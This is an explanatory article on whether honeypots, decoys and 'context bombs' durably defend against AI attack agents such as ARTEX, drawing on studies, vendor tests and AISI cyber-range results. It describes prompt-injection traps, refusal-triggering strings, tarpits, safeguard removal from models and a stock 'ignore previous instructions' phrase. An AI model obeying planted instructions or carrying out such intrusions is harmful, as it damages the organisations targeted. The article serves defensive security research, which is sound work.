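# Deception as a defence against AI attackers: durable protection or temporary advantage?

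## Honeypots, decoys and AI attackers

A honeypot is a computer system that a defender sets up so that intruders will attack it. It has no legitimate users, so any contact with it is suspect. Defenders have used honeypots since at least the 1980s, according to *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of honeypots and large language models. A honeypot is one kind of decoy, which is any fake asset planted for an intruder to find. A decoy can be a whole server, a login page or a single line in a text file.

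For most of that history the intruder was a person or a script. A script tries the same list of things everywhere and detects very little, while a skilled person notices a lot but works slowly. Many intruders are now attack agents, which are language models that plan and carry out an intrusion by calling tools and reading the results, with little or no human help. Some security firms think decoys work unusually well against this kind of attacker. Snehal Antani, chief executive of the cybersecurity firm Horizon3, told a briefing in October 2026 that good deception plus fast containment can "render AI attackers completely obsolete". *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026) reports that Antani also conceded that a capable attacker may still recognise the deception. If so, the advantage could shrink with every new model.

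### A small network with traps in it

Suppose a firm has four important machines: a public web server, a file server, a customer database and a backup server. The administrator adds a honeypot, a fifth machine that is named to look like a second backup server and that no employee has any reason to open. The administrator also leaves a text file on the file server with a fake username and password for the customer database. The password doesn't work, but the database raises an alarm when anyone tries it. Fake data like this, whose use reveals an intruder, is called a honeytoken or canary.

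Now suppose an intruder gets in through a flaw in the web server. Deception can help the firm in four ways.

A planted password can reveal an intruder. Ordinary logs record a huge number of events, and Bridges and colleagues point out that single entries often hold too little information to separate an attack from normal work. An attempt to log in with the planted password is much easier to interpret, because no legitimate user or program has a reason to make one.

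A decoy can divert an intruder, who can't attack the real backup server while busy on a fake one. This relies on the intruder preferring the fake, but a defender can also force the diversion. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) put a router in front of a web application. Once a visitor touches a decoy or otherwise confirms itself as an attacker, the router sends all its later requests to an isolated clone of the real service. Any later attack that succeeds then compromises the clone rather than the real service.

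Deception can delay an intruder, which helps if the firm uses the time to fix the vulnerability or revoke passwords. Some of the delay comes from decoys the intruder never encounters because, as Bridges and colleagues note, an attacker who thinks honeypots may be present has a reason to check each system before risking a valuable secret technique on it.

A firm can also use a honeypot to gather intelligence on an intruder's tools and methods, without the traffic of real employees mixed in.

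Bridges and colleagues fold these into two goals, occupying attackers and learning about them. Keeping the four separate is useful because they depend on the intruder doing different things. An alarm only needs the intruder to touch it once, and what the intruder believes after that hardly matters. Delay and intelligence usually require the intruder to stay, which a simple fake rarely achieves. Designers therefore distinguish low-interaction honeypots, which simulate a few responses and are cheap and safe, from high-interaction honeypots, which are generally real systems. High-interaction honeypots are more convincing, but they take more work to run and carry more risk if an intruder takes them over.

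### The loop inside an attack agent

A language model on its own only produces text. It needs a harness to attack anything, which is the software that gives it tools, instructions, memory and stopping rules. The harness passes the model a goal and a record of what has happened so far, and the model replies with a tool call, such as a network scan. The harness runs the scan, adds the output to the record and passes everything back to the model for its next decision.

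In the small firm's network, the first scan would return five machines, one of them a decoy. The agent might then list the files on the file server, find the planted password and try it on the database. The administrator wrote the bait that the agent would encounter at each step.

A harness can be simple. In one campaign that Google investigated, an attacker built one from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions, with prewritten playbooks for scanning and harvesting passwords. The attack compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*.

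Microsoft's analysis of a break-in at an internet provider shows the loop in detail. The intruders used CyberStrikeAI, a framework designed for authorised security testing. According to Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026), the operation was querying subscriber records seven minutes after the first recovered command, and by thirteen minutes it had placed remote-control scripts on three more servers. When direct connections to the outside failed, it turned one of those servers into a relay. When a probe of an Oracle database service failed, the agent changed a packet offset from 26 to 28 bytes, raised the timeout from six seconds to eight, and tried again. A person may well have been guiding the whole operation, but did not need to make those small corrections by hand.

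Corrections like these make agents effective, but they also give the target's owner some influence over the agent. The database service's response shaped what the agent tried next, and if the service had been a decoy, the defender would have written that response. A human intruder also depends on what the target returns, but an agent may take thousands of such steps without anyone monitoring them, and almost all its information about a particular network comes from that network.

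Language models have a weakness that human intruders do not share. They receive both the operator's orders and the target's output as text, and must distinguish between them. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text where a model will read it, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. A defender could write a login banner that says the agent's task is complete or directs it to another machine. Roh and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents followed instructions hidden in the output of their tools.

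A model's context window also limits how much text it can take into account at once. A long intrusion can produce more output than fits, so the harness must drop or summarise some of it. A defender who controls how much the target returns can try to influence what gets lost.

Honeypots and decoys do not give defenders control over an AI attacker, because the agent can compare one answer with another or test a suspicious service before relying on it. Its operator can also tell it in advance to distrust anything that looks too convenient.

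### ARTEX and the intrusions of 2026

The best-known harness in criminal use is ARTEX, an open-source framework released in July 2026 by a developer using the name Autumn-27. It was meant for penetration testing, in which a system's owner authorises someone to try to break in. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the operator states a goal in ordinary language and a group of agents turns it into commands. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI*, adds that "planner" agents break the attack into steps that "worker" agents carry out. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the operator connects one. On the copies that attackers control, the FBI found mostly Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family, which are cheap and capable and do not appear to resist when the operator presents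 the job as a penetration test.

Attackers picked up ARTEX within weeks. The FBI dates malicious use to at least as early as August, and Roh and colleagues, drawing on Google and Microsoft, report that both financially motivated groups and spies were using it by the end of that month. In October, Google's security teams published *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), a long report on defending against such tools. A month later, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had used it to speed up their existing work. Four have links to China (Salt Typhoon, Crystal Typhoon, Storm-0940 and Storm-3358) and two to North Korea (Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet).

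According to the FBI, some of these intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. The FBI's original alert stated that a compromise of ConnectWise Cloud Backup customers "enabled access" to more than 2,250 further organisations' accounts, a figure that has been widely repeated. But the version of the alert published six days later in Little Apple Post's *FBI warning* (2026) refers only to attempted sign-ins.

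*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that on October 8 ARTEX's developer acknowledged that malicious actors had abused the tool, denied responsibility for their crimes and eventually took the code down. But copies and a paid version stayed in circulation. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) relays a count of 8,427 ARTEX control consoles visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Researchers and authorised testers run some of those, so the count is a better measure of the tool's spread than of its criminal use. The public code also helps defenders. Some use ARTEX as the attacker in their experiments, and others have built honeypots that attack it.

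The AI's share of the work varies. According to ThreatRoundup, people still choose the targets and supervise the runs. *When AI Becomes the Hacker*, in Digital Forensics Magazine, describes an earlier espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, which Anthropic uncovered. The company's own model, Claude, performed an estimated 80–90% of the tactical operations, while people kept the strategic decisions. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency stressed that none of the weaknesses these attacks exploit are novel, and is concerned about their speed, scale and persistence.

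That profile looks promising for a defender with decoys. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, lists the typical marks of an agent-run attack. One is the use of newly discovered credentials, which a planted password is meant to catch. But the FBI's earlier alert records ARTEX operations checking which Windows machines lacked a particular security product. Agents that already map a network's defences could presumably learn to look for its decoys too.

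### The AI Security Institute's network tests

Attackers using ARTEX mostly choose cheap models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier AI, has tested stronger models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model must break into by itself. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended range deliberately built with a way in.

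The AI Security Institute then built Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, with stronger security controls and no planted route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on December 1, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen on its ranges before. This matters for deception because an attacker that runs experiments on a network can also run them on a decoy.

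Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. The institute switched off their cyber safeguards. A setup error gave them more internal access at the start than the institute had intended, though no passwords. The range was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Even so, the institute regards the results as a lower bound.

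The test condition that matters most for deception is that the Zero Energy network had automated controls but no security team watching and responding, so a honeytoken would have alerted nobody. The AI Security Institute made a similar point about its earlier ranges, where the model faced no penalty for setting off an alert. An agent in that position has no reason to hesitate over a suspicious password. The tests therefore show how skilled the attackers facing decoys may be, but they give little evidence of how those attackers behave when one wrong step can end the operation.

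### Three tests of durability

An experiment in which agents fall for a decoy shows only that those agents fell for it under those instructions. To count as durable, the benefit should also survive an attacker who is more capable, one who expects deception in general, and one who knows this particular design. These traits can occur separately, since a strong model may never think to look for traps and a weak one may have a good checklist for finding them. The decoy can still be of benefit after it is detected, because an intruder who takes an hour to see through it has lost that hour.

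More capable AI attackers could make some decoys less effective, because better models know more about how real systems look, keep more of the evidence in view and notice when two details do not fit. A decoy that depends on the agent's carelessness would then lose value with each release. But some fakes leave nothing to notice. If a planted password differs from a real one only in what happens when someone uses it, even a more capable agent can't tell them apart by inspecting them. Such an agent may also search more thoroughly, and so touch more of what the defender has planted.

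An attacker may be able to make an AI agent expect deception by adding just one sentence to its instructions. If agents fall for decoys mainly because nobody has warned them, defenders could lose their advantage without any progress in AI. But suspicion can also make an agent less effective. Real networks are full of carelessly stored passwords and forgotten servers, so an agent that avoids everything convenient will miss many genuine openings. An agent that checks everything first will spend more time and money, and its checks may set off alarms.

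Most decoys have a fingerprint, some behaviour that distinguishes them from the real thing. Once one attacker finds it, a harness developer can add a check for it to every copy, and a product installed in the same form at thousands of firms could fail everywhere at once. But an attacker can know how a trap works without knowing where it is. An intruder may be certain that a small firm plants false database passwords and still be unable to tell which of the ten passwords it has found raises the alarm.

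## Traps built on language-model weaknesses, and what longer context changes

In 2024, researchers began designing decoys specifically for AI attackers, based on mistakes that language models make and skilled people mostly don't. Such a trap can work only as long as models have the weakness it exploits. Several early ones relied on models losing track of what they had read, and vendors now advertise context windows of a million tokens or more (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). Those traps should be failing by now if poor memory was the problem, and some are, but mostly for other reasons.

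### Instructions planted in decoys

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, used prompt injection to count AI attackers on the open internet. They took an open-source honeypot that imitates a server accepting remote logins and planted instructions in its login banner, command output and some of its files. A script can't understand such instructions, and a person needs several seconds to read them and type a reply. The language-model agents in Reworr and Volkov's own tests typically replied within 1.7 seconds, so a visitor that obeyed the instructions that quickly was probably a language model.

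Over about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 interaction attempts, among which Reworr and Volkov identified eight potential AI agents. Following a planted instruction was enough to count as a potential agent. In one of these sessions, the gaps between commands often exceeded ten seconds, so the visitor may have been a person following the instruction. An earlier post about the project, *Hunting for AI Hackers*, reported that of 7,584,034 attempts at that point, seven had passed only the instruction test and one had also passed a timing test.

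These numbers are a poor guide to how common AI attackers are now. They date from when attack agents were new and come from only ten internet addresses. The method also misses any agent that ignores the planted text, because such an agent looks like an ordinary script. As models get better at resisting injection, this kind of honeypot will catch a smaller share of AI attackers.

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system built at about the same time that uses the same weakness for sabotage. Mantis first presents an easy target as a decoy, either a file server that lets anyone log in or a login page with an obvious database flaw. Both are common in hacking competitions, and published solutions to those competitions are a major source of models' security knowledge, so Pasquini and colleagues expected agents to attack the decoys before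 the real services. Once an agent exploits a decoy, the decoy's next response contains instructions formatted so that a person looking at the same screen wouldn't see them.

Mantis sends its instructions only after the break-in because only an attacker would exploit the flaw, so ordinary visitors never receive them. It also waits because Pasquini and colleagues found agents easier to manipulate just after a success. The instructions can lead the agent into a "tarpit", an endless series of pointless actions with as much text as possible to read at each step. They can instead make the agent open a connection that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine, which may be illegal. Mantis was over 95% effective against agents running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

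Those models are old, and crude injection seems to work much less well now. It was already unreliable in 2024. In Reworr and Volkov's laboratory tests on GPT-4o, a direct order to ignore previous instructions worked 82% of the time on one agent design and 6% on another, while text presented as an important message worked every time on both. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) added injected instructions to traps that could work without them. This lowered the success rate for most kinds of trap, often because the model or its hosting service recognised the manipulation. In November 2026 the security firm NebuSec tried direct injection on ARTEX eight times and failed each time, according to David (2026) in *ARTEX Honeypots*.

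Subtler text can still steer an agent. In *ARTEX, go hack yourself* (2026), Kevin Joensen of the Danish firm Baldur describes running ARTEX, with GLM-5.3 as the model, against the company's own website. The site contained comments that seemed to leak valuable keys. According to Landymore's *You Know the Fearsome AI Hacker That's Terrorizing the World Right Now?* (2026), the agent took the bait and then suspected a trap. Joensen responded with a series of error messages that made careful inspection look laborious, and the agent ran the planted script without inspecting it.

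The planted text worked mainly as bait, although Landymore calls it prompt injection. A model that perfectly separated its operator's orders from the target's text would still have had a reason to go after those keys. Better resistance to injection stops traps that rely on injection, but it does much less against bait.

### Traps that provoke a refusal

Safety training makes commercial models refuse certain requests, and a defender can trigger that refusal on purpose. Tracebit's *Context bombs* describes how to do this with a short string planted in a decoy secret. Across five models and 152 attack runs, Tracebit, which sells decoys and so has an interest in the result, found that a single string cut complete takeovers of a cloud account from 36% of runs to 1%. Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable agent in the test, gained administrator access in 93% of runs without the string and in none with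 it.

Here a more capable model gave the attacker no protection, because the trap did not involve its hacking skill. But the defender has to know what the model will refuse. According to Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026), Western models stopped reliably at text about dangerous biology, while Chinese models accessed through Chinese providers stopped at Chinese text on politically sensitive topics. Schneier on Security's *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* raises the more basic objection that the technique only works on agents with guardrails, and more attackers will run models without any.

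Tracebit tested that objection in September 2026 on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, and on "abliterated" versions of it, which had been modified to remove refusals. *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* reports a new planted text that stopped both the original and the abliterated versions without needing a refusal. In 82 attacks on the company's test range, the abliterated versions reached administrator access in 2.3% of runs, compared with 20.5% for the original, apparently because removing refusals had damaged the model. That is some comfort to defenders, but Tracebit tested only one small model. A stronger one might not suffer the same damage, or its developer might be able to train it without refusals from the start.

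### Misdirection, odd characters and short memories

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues presented a much broader collection of traps at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. They listed seven weaknesses of language models and devised 15 techniques to exploit them. Eleven of the 15 rely on telling the agent something false, and only one requires prompt injection.

| Weakness | Kind of trap that uses it |
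|---|---|
| Preference for patterns common in training data | Signs of a famous vulnerability that isn't there |
| Trust in whatever the target returns | A log entry claiming that every known flaw is fixed |
| Limited memory | Large amounts of irrelevant material |
| Habit of following one lead to its end | Deeply nested folders, or files that refer to each other in a circle |
| Hallucination | Promises of passwords that don't exist |
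| Confusion over unusual characters | Text that people and models read differently |
| Safety training | Text that provokes a refusal |

In one experiment, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave an agent a file server with many ordinary folders and one labelled as private, which contained a chain of 250 more folders, each inside the last. The agent followed the chain to the bottom in all 20 trials.

The unusual characters exploit tokenisation, the step that splits text into tokens before the model reads it. A password can contain characters that reach the model but don't appear on a person's screen, or the reverse. A person and a model that copy the same password then produce different strings, so the failed login shows which kind of intruder found it. Some characters consistently distinguished people from all four models tested: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B.

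Ayzenshteyn and colleagues then measured most of the techniques one at a time. They planted 249 messages in 17 kinds of material, such as web pages, configuration files and service banners, and tested them against three attack harnesses running on the same four models. The traps' average success rate ranged from 55% to 68%, depending on the model. This measure is generous, because misinformation counted as a success if it got into the agent's summary of its findings, even though an agent can still check a false lead and move on.

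The best-known result, a 100% success rate for the defence on eleven practice machines, comes from a tougher test of whole attacks. PentestGPT, a penetration-testing harness running GPT-4o, attacked each machine three times undefended and three times with ten traps planted on it. It never broke into a defended machine. But without traps it gained initial access in only 14 of 33 runs and never got into four of the eleven machines, so its failure on those four can't be credited to the traps. On the other seven the traps had a large effect, though against a harness and model that look weak by 2026 standards.

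Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence. A prompt containing a description of the traps and an instruction to avoid them cut the success rate of a single trap from 84% to 1%. But the agent also flagged 94% of harmless material as a trap, so it could hardly attack anything. The best compromise was a majority vote among several detectors, which let traps succeed 14% of the time and wrongly flagged 25% of harmless material.

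They argue that even 14% favours the defender, because an intruder meets many traps. If each one works with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* traps works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.14 and *n* = 10, that is about 78%. The formula assumes that the traps succeed or fail independently. An agent that can recognise one fake memo from the IT department will probably recognise the next nine, so the true figure could be a lot lower.

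### What a larger context window fixes

An agent that can keep a whole intrusion in its context has advantages against these traps. It can check whether it has already opened a folder, compare the version number a server gave in the first scan with the one it gives an hour later, and detect that the last four leads from the same machine went nowhere. If three files refer to each other in a circle, it can recognise the first file and stop after one pass, while an agent that has lost track of that file might follow the references indefinitely.

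Some of the forgetting in the 2025 tests was also easy to fix. PentestGPT kept only the last five commands in its chat history, far fewer than GPT-4o could have held, and a harness developer can raise that limit without waiting for a better model.

But the agents in those tests often failed even when they had retained the relevant information. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo identified the files as circular, then followed them again on the assumption that they must have missed something. By the third pass, PentestGPT with GPT-4o was inventing hidden files, and by the eighth it was inventing hidden credentials. More memory wouldn't have helped, because the model had already identified the loop and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

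Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment. They gave PentestGPT a task list with one obviously valuable item, a set of verified login details ready to use, and kept adding irrelevant tasks. The agent chose the valuable item every time at first, but only about 20% of the time once the list had grown by some 10,000 tokens, or around 60 tasks. The list still fit in the context windows of all four models, the smallest of which was 128,000 tokens, but the models could not reliably pick out the right task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a window of two million tokens, also struggled.

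All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may do far better on the same list, but practitioners still complain about the problem. In *Don't trust large context windows*, Garrit (2026) writes that models start to lose focus at around 100,000 tokens, whatever the advertised limit, though this is one software developer's opinion. Decoys can supply noise, and in an October talk, *The State of Context Engineering*, Breunig (2026) argued that giving a model clear, consistent instructions without noise will remain difficult however good models get.

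Harnesses often summarise a long record anyway, and Garrit points out that the model writing the summary has already begun to lose focus by then. Summaries can also make decoys harder to detect. The original record might show that a database password came from a suspiciously convenient file that nobody had edited for a year, while the summary might list only the password. An agent that later checks whether to trust the password would then lack the details it needs.

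An agent with a longer memory also retains false information for longer. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that once an agent had read a false claim, even in the code of a web page, it took the claim into account at every later step. An agent with a short memory would eventually have lost the claim and might then have tested the machine again.

Decoys can also make an attack slower and more expensive, because the model rereads the record at every step, including anything a decoy has added to it. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues lured PentestGPT into listing every writable file on a machine, more than 2,000 of them, and each later step took 60 times as long.

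Suppose an agent runs for 100 steps and a decoy returns 50,000 tokens of junk at step 20. The model processes the junk again at each of the 80 remaining steps, which adds four million tokens. At the prices *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists for two OpenAI models, that costs roughly $8 with GPT-6 Sol and $40 with GPT-6 Astra. Discounts for repeated input would lower the cost. A harness that deletes the junk early would avoid most of the cost, but only if the agent recognises the text as junk.

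Longer context therefore helps an agent most against loops and contradictions, provided the model also reasons well about what it remembers. It does little against a tempting file or text that triggers a refusal, because either can work the first time the agent reads it.

### Thirteen static traps against newer agents

Wang and colleagues tested how the early traps perform against 2026 models. They used static decoys, which don't change in response to what the attacker does, and adapted 13 of them from *Cloak, Honey, Trap* and Mantis. They were also proposing an adaptive system to replace such decoys, so they had a reason to want the static ones to fail.

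The researchers first measured "interference", the share of an agent's first 20 steps in which a trap affected its behaviour. It averaged below 0.2, or fewer than four of the 20 steps, across six models and six kinds of trap. They then set up all 13 traps together against four agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3. Each agent had three attempts at attacking each of 15 web applications with known critical vulnerabilities, with up to 200 tool calls per attempt.

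The agents succeeded in 29 of the 60 pairings of agent and application, both without traps and with all 13 in place. Each of the four models exploited the same number of applications in both conditions, from 13 of 15 for Claude Opus 4.6 to two for MiniMax M3.

Wang and colleagues read the agents' records to find out why the traps failed. Six failed because they had nothing to do with what the agent was trying at the time. An agent halfway through exploiting one flaw ignored injected instructions and claims about unrelated flaws. Five failed because they were easy to check. For example, one trap advertised a user account with a weak password, but the agent looked at the machine's list of users, found no such account and dropped the idea. The remaining two relied on unusual characters, but the agents recovered the intended text and continued an attack that was already working.

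None of these reasons involves the size of the context window. Two of the 13 traps targeted memory, one with a long list of irrelevant vulnerabilities and the other by prompting the agent to produce an enormous file listing. Neither made an agent take more than two extra actions. The agents didn't need a large memory to resist these traps, because they dismissed the bait before it could fill their context.

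How to judge the result also depends on the defender's goal. Five of the traps drew one or two actions before the agent gave up on them. That makes them nearly useless for delaying an intruder, but one action can be enough to set off an alarm.

Better models may not be the reason these traps went from complete success in the 2025 result to complete failure in this one, because nearly everything else changed too. Both teams used PentestGPT, but Wang and colleagues used a later version that works more independently. The 2025 agent had to take over a whole machine in two stages and could meet traps all over it, while the 2026 agents only had to exploit one flaw in a web application. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues drew their ten traps per machine from the combinations of technique and location that had worked best in earlier tests. Wang and colleagues rewrote the traps to fit into web pages and other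 output that the agent's tools would show it. This rewriting probably weakened the Mantis trap in particular, since its designers deliberately held back the injection until an agent had broken into a decoy.

The scoring differs as well. Wang and colleagues counted a pair as exploited if any of three attempts succeeded, which can hide a moderate effect. If traps cut an agent's chance of success per attempt from 90% to 50%, its chance of at least one success in three attempts falls only from 99.9% to 87.5%. A successful attack would also count the same if traps doubled the time it took. A clean comparison would test GPT-4o and a newer model in the same harness, against the same machines and traps. Still, 2026 agents that nobody had warned got past 13 published traps with no measurable loss of success, which is evidence against copying those traps unchanged.

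### Traps that waste time

Tests by Tracebit in October 2026 point in the other direction. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* covers nine traps and seven models, in simulated company accounts on Amazon's cloud service AWS. The company extended the term "context bomb" to cover these traps. Most of them offer the agent something that looks valuable and takes a long time to get, rather than trying to provoke a refusal.

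One trap gives the agent encrypted material in stages, each of which takes real work to crack. Another is a password recovery service that loses some of the data, and others make the agent wait and retry. A fake security report labels the company's real assets as canaries so that the agent will avoid them.

*'Context Bombs' Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the traps cut attack success by up to 91% and raised the cost of a successful attack 23-fold. With all nine traps in place, OpenAI's Astra model took nearly nine times as long per run and completed fewer than half as many objectives, so each objective took roughly 18 times as long.

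These traps were also fixed in advance, yet they occupied agents that would probably have dismissed the 13 traps that Wang and colleagues tested. The likely reason is that these traps take more work to check. An agent can disprove a fake user account with one command, but it has to decrypt an encrypted archive to find out that it contains nothing useful, and partial progress gives it a reason to continue.

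Recognising the trap didn't always help the agent escape it either. In one run, GLM 5.3 went through 825 pages of results from a decoy service, all built from the same six fragments, and recognised that the supply was effectively endless. In another passage that Tracebit quotes, the same model wrote, "The treadmill MUST end somewhere." The circular-file problem seen in 2025 also affects this much newer model.

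GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached objectives less often with the fake report in place. Some agents accepted its warnings and stopped early, leaving real weaknesses untouched. But Astra reached objectives sooner with the report than without it. Tracebit doesn't give a cause, but a report that lists real targets as fake shows any attacker who doesn't believe it where the real targets are. This kind of trap may therefore help attackers once models learn to doubt it.

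The headline figures warrant caution, partly because Tracebit sells this kind of defence and chose the environment, the traps and the scoring. It does run controls and, according to its own account of the test range, repeats each technique ten times on each model. In the same account, Tracebit admits that some agents spotted the fake AWS and that others completed attacks that the scoring code missed.

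The two-hour limit matters even more, because a trap that only delayed the agent gets credit for defeating it when time runs out. A criminal could set a longer limit and pay for the extra time with a stolen card. Tracebit's results are therefore better evidence that these traps delay attackers than that they prevent break-ins. How useful the delay is depends on whether defenders use it to remove the intruder.

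### Traps for the attacker's own software

The seven honeypots in NebuSec's *ArtexPot* counterattack ARTEX without using prompt injection. David describes three approaches. One honeypot exploits a flaw in a standard tool that an agent would naturally use to collect what the honeypot offers. Three contain data files that run code when software opens them in the usual way. The other three require the agent to run an unfamiliar program to get working credentials. NebuSec found that in these three the agent recognised the risk but ran the program anyway because the credentials were real.

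NebuSec ran an unmodified copy of ARTEX against the first six honeypots, with three runs each using DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 per honeypot. In 33 of the 36 runs, the honeypot ran NebuSec's code inside ARTEX's container, the enclosed environment where the tool operates. Most runs took less than three minutes, and the fastest took 27 seconds. NebuSec used what it had learned to build the seventh honeypot, which succeeded in 8 of 8 runs. To count as a success, the honeypot had to complete four separate tasks on the attacker's machine, not just get a signal back from it.

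These are laboratory results on one version of one tool, and the success rate against real criminals could be very different. But they don't depend on one team's setup. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports that two security teams showed how a target could run code inside the container that holds ARTEX's credentials. Joensen found another gap in the harness when he pointed a subdomain of his company's domain to the address that every computer uses for itself, and ARTEX began to scan its own machine.

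A longer context window offers almost no protection here. Four of the seven honeypots require no mistake from the model beyond routine exploration, because the damage happens when a normal tool processes a normal-looking file. A more capable model might inspect files more carefully, but it would have to inspect every file this way, which is slow.

The remedy is to change the harness. In the version NebuSec tested, every agent and command shared one container with full administrator rights and unrestricted internet access. That container also held the key to the operator's AI account, the database passwords and the key that secures ARTEX's control console. David recommends running each task in its own sandbox, an isolated environment that the harness deletes afterwards, with no secrets inside and limited network access, so that a trap could still be triggered but would have access to very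 little.

Any competent developer could build that, and NebuSec has published its code for attackers to study. 葉 (2026) reports, in the Taiwanese news article *反制AI滲透測試工具 資安團隊推開源蜜罐反駭攻擊者*, a concern that publication will prompt attackers to fix the flaws, and the firm's reply that secrecy is not a lasting defence. ArtexPot in its present form would therefore probably fail against an attacker who knows the design. But an operator who runs an old, unmodified copy of ARTEX stays exposed, however good the model connected to it is.

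## What attackers do once they suspect a decoy

Some agents in these tests suspected a trap but continued anyway. GLM 5.3 kept reading from a decoy service after working out that it was endless, and ARTEX ran programs it had recognised as risky. If AI attackers usually behave like this, a decoy can keep working after the attacker has recognised it. Researchers first studied the effect of suspicion on people, and the experiments on language models use designs from those studies.

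### Professional hackers on a network of decoys

Much of the later work builds on the Tularosa study. In that study, 139 red-teamers (professionals who attack computer systems with the owner's permission) each spent a day trying to break into a simulated company network. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the results of 123 of them.

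Each participant worked alone on a separate copy of the same network, which had 50 real machines. For about half of the participants, the researchers added 50 decoys. These answered scans almost exactly like real machines, but every exploit against them failed. The researchers also told roughly half of the participants, some with decoys and some without, that there might be deception on the network, without saying what kind.

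The table shows two measures of progress, averaged per participant. EternalBlue is an attack on a well-known Windows flaw, which the researchers left unpatched on several machines.

| Group | EternalBlue attempts detected on real machines | Successful exploits reported |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 3.87 | 8.4 |
| No decoys, warning | 3.82 | 4.8 |
| Decoys, no warning | 2.90 | 2.3 |
| Decoys and warning | 0.87 | 1.9 |

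Decoys hindered participants whether or not they expected them, and those who faced both decoys and a warning made the least progress. The effect of a warning alone is less clear. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites Tularosa as evidence that awareness alone changes how attackers behave, but Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found no statistically significant effect from a warning on a network without decoys. They suspect the simulated network was too tidy, with few of the odd settings and user mistakes that an intruder could mistake for a trap. Some participants still believed they were being deceived, and one blamed deception for most of a day spent in "rabbit holes".

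On the networks with decoys, warned participants went looking for them. They set off their first alert after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for unwarned participants, and aimed twice as many attacks at decoys. But only 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 in an unwarned group of the same size. The warning seems to have made people probe more decoys but go less far with each one. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys.

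This behaviour suits a defender who mainly wants an alarm. Every participant who faced decoys set off an alert before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine.

Part of the effect on people was emotional, so software may not respond the same way. According to *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021), red-teamers who believed in the deception were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt and to become frustrated. The network also had no defenders watching it, and Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect attackers to behave differently if being caught has real consequences.

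### A questionnaire about bait

*Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) tested bait with a questionnaire, because building a whole network for every experiment is slow. Each question shows a short piece of text that an intruder might see, such as a list of files or the headers that a web server sends with a page. Participants can mark any line as something to exploit or as a trap, or leave it alone. Marking a line as a trap means they would definitely avoid it so as not to set off an alarm.

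Of the 174 texts, 71 contain a trap, 23 contain only a real weakness, and 80 are ordinary material. A typical trap is a file called "keys.json" in an otherwise normal home directory. Some texts with traps also contain a real weakness, so the researchers could see whether the trap distracted people from it.

The participants, 35 security professionals and 12 players of hacking competitions, marked the trap for exploitation in 37% of their answers, recognised it as a trap in 15%, and didn't mark it either way in the remaining 48%. People therefore fell for traps fairly rarely more because they passed over the bait than because they deliberately avoided it. They spent a median of 19 seconds on each question, and most had no reward for doing well.

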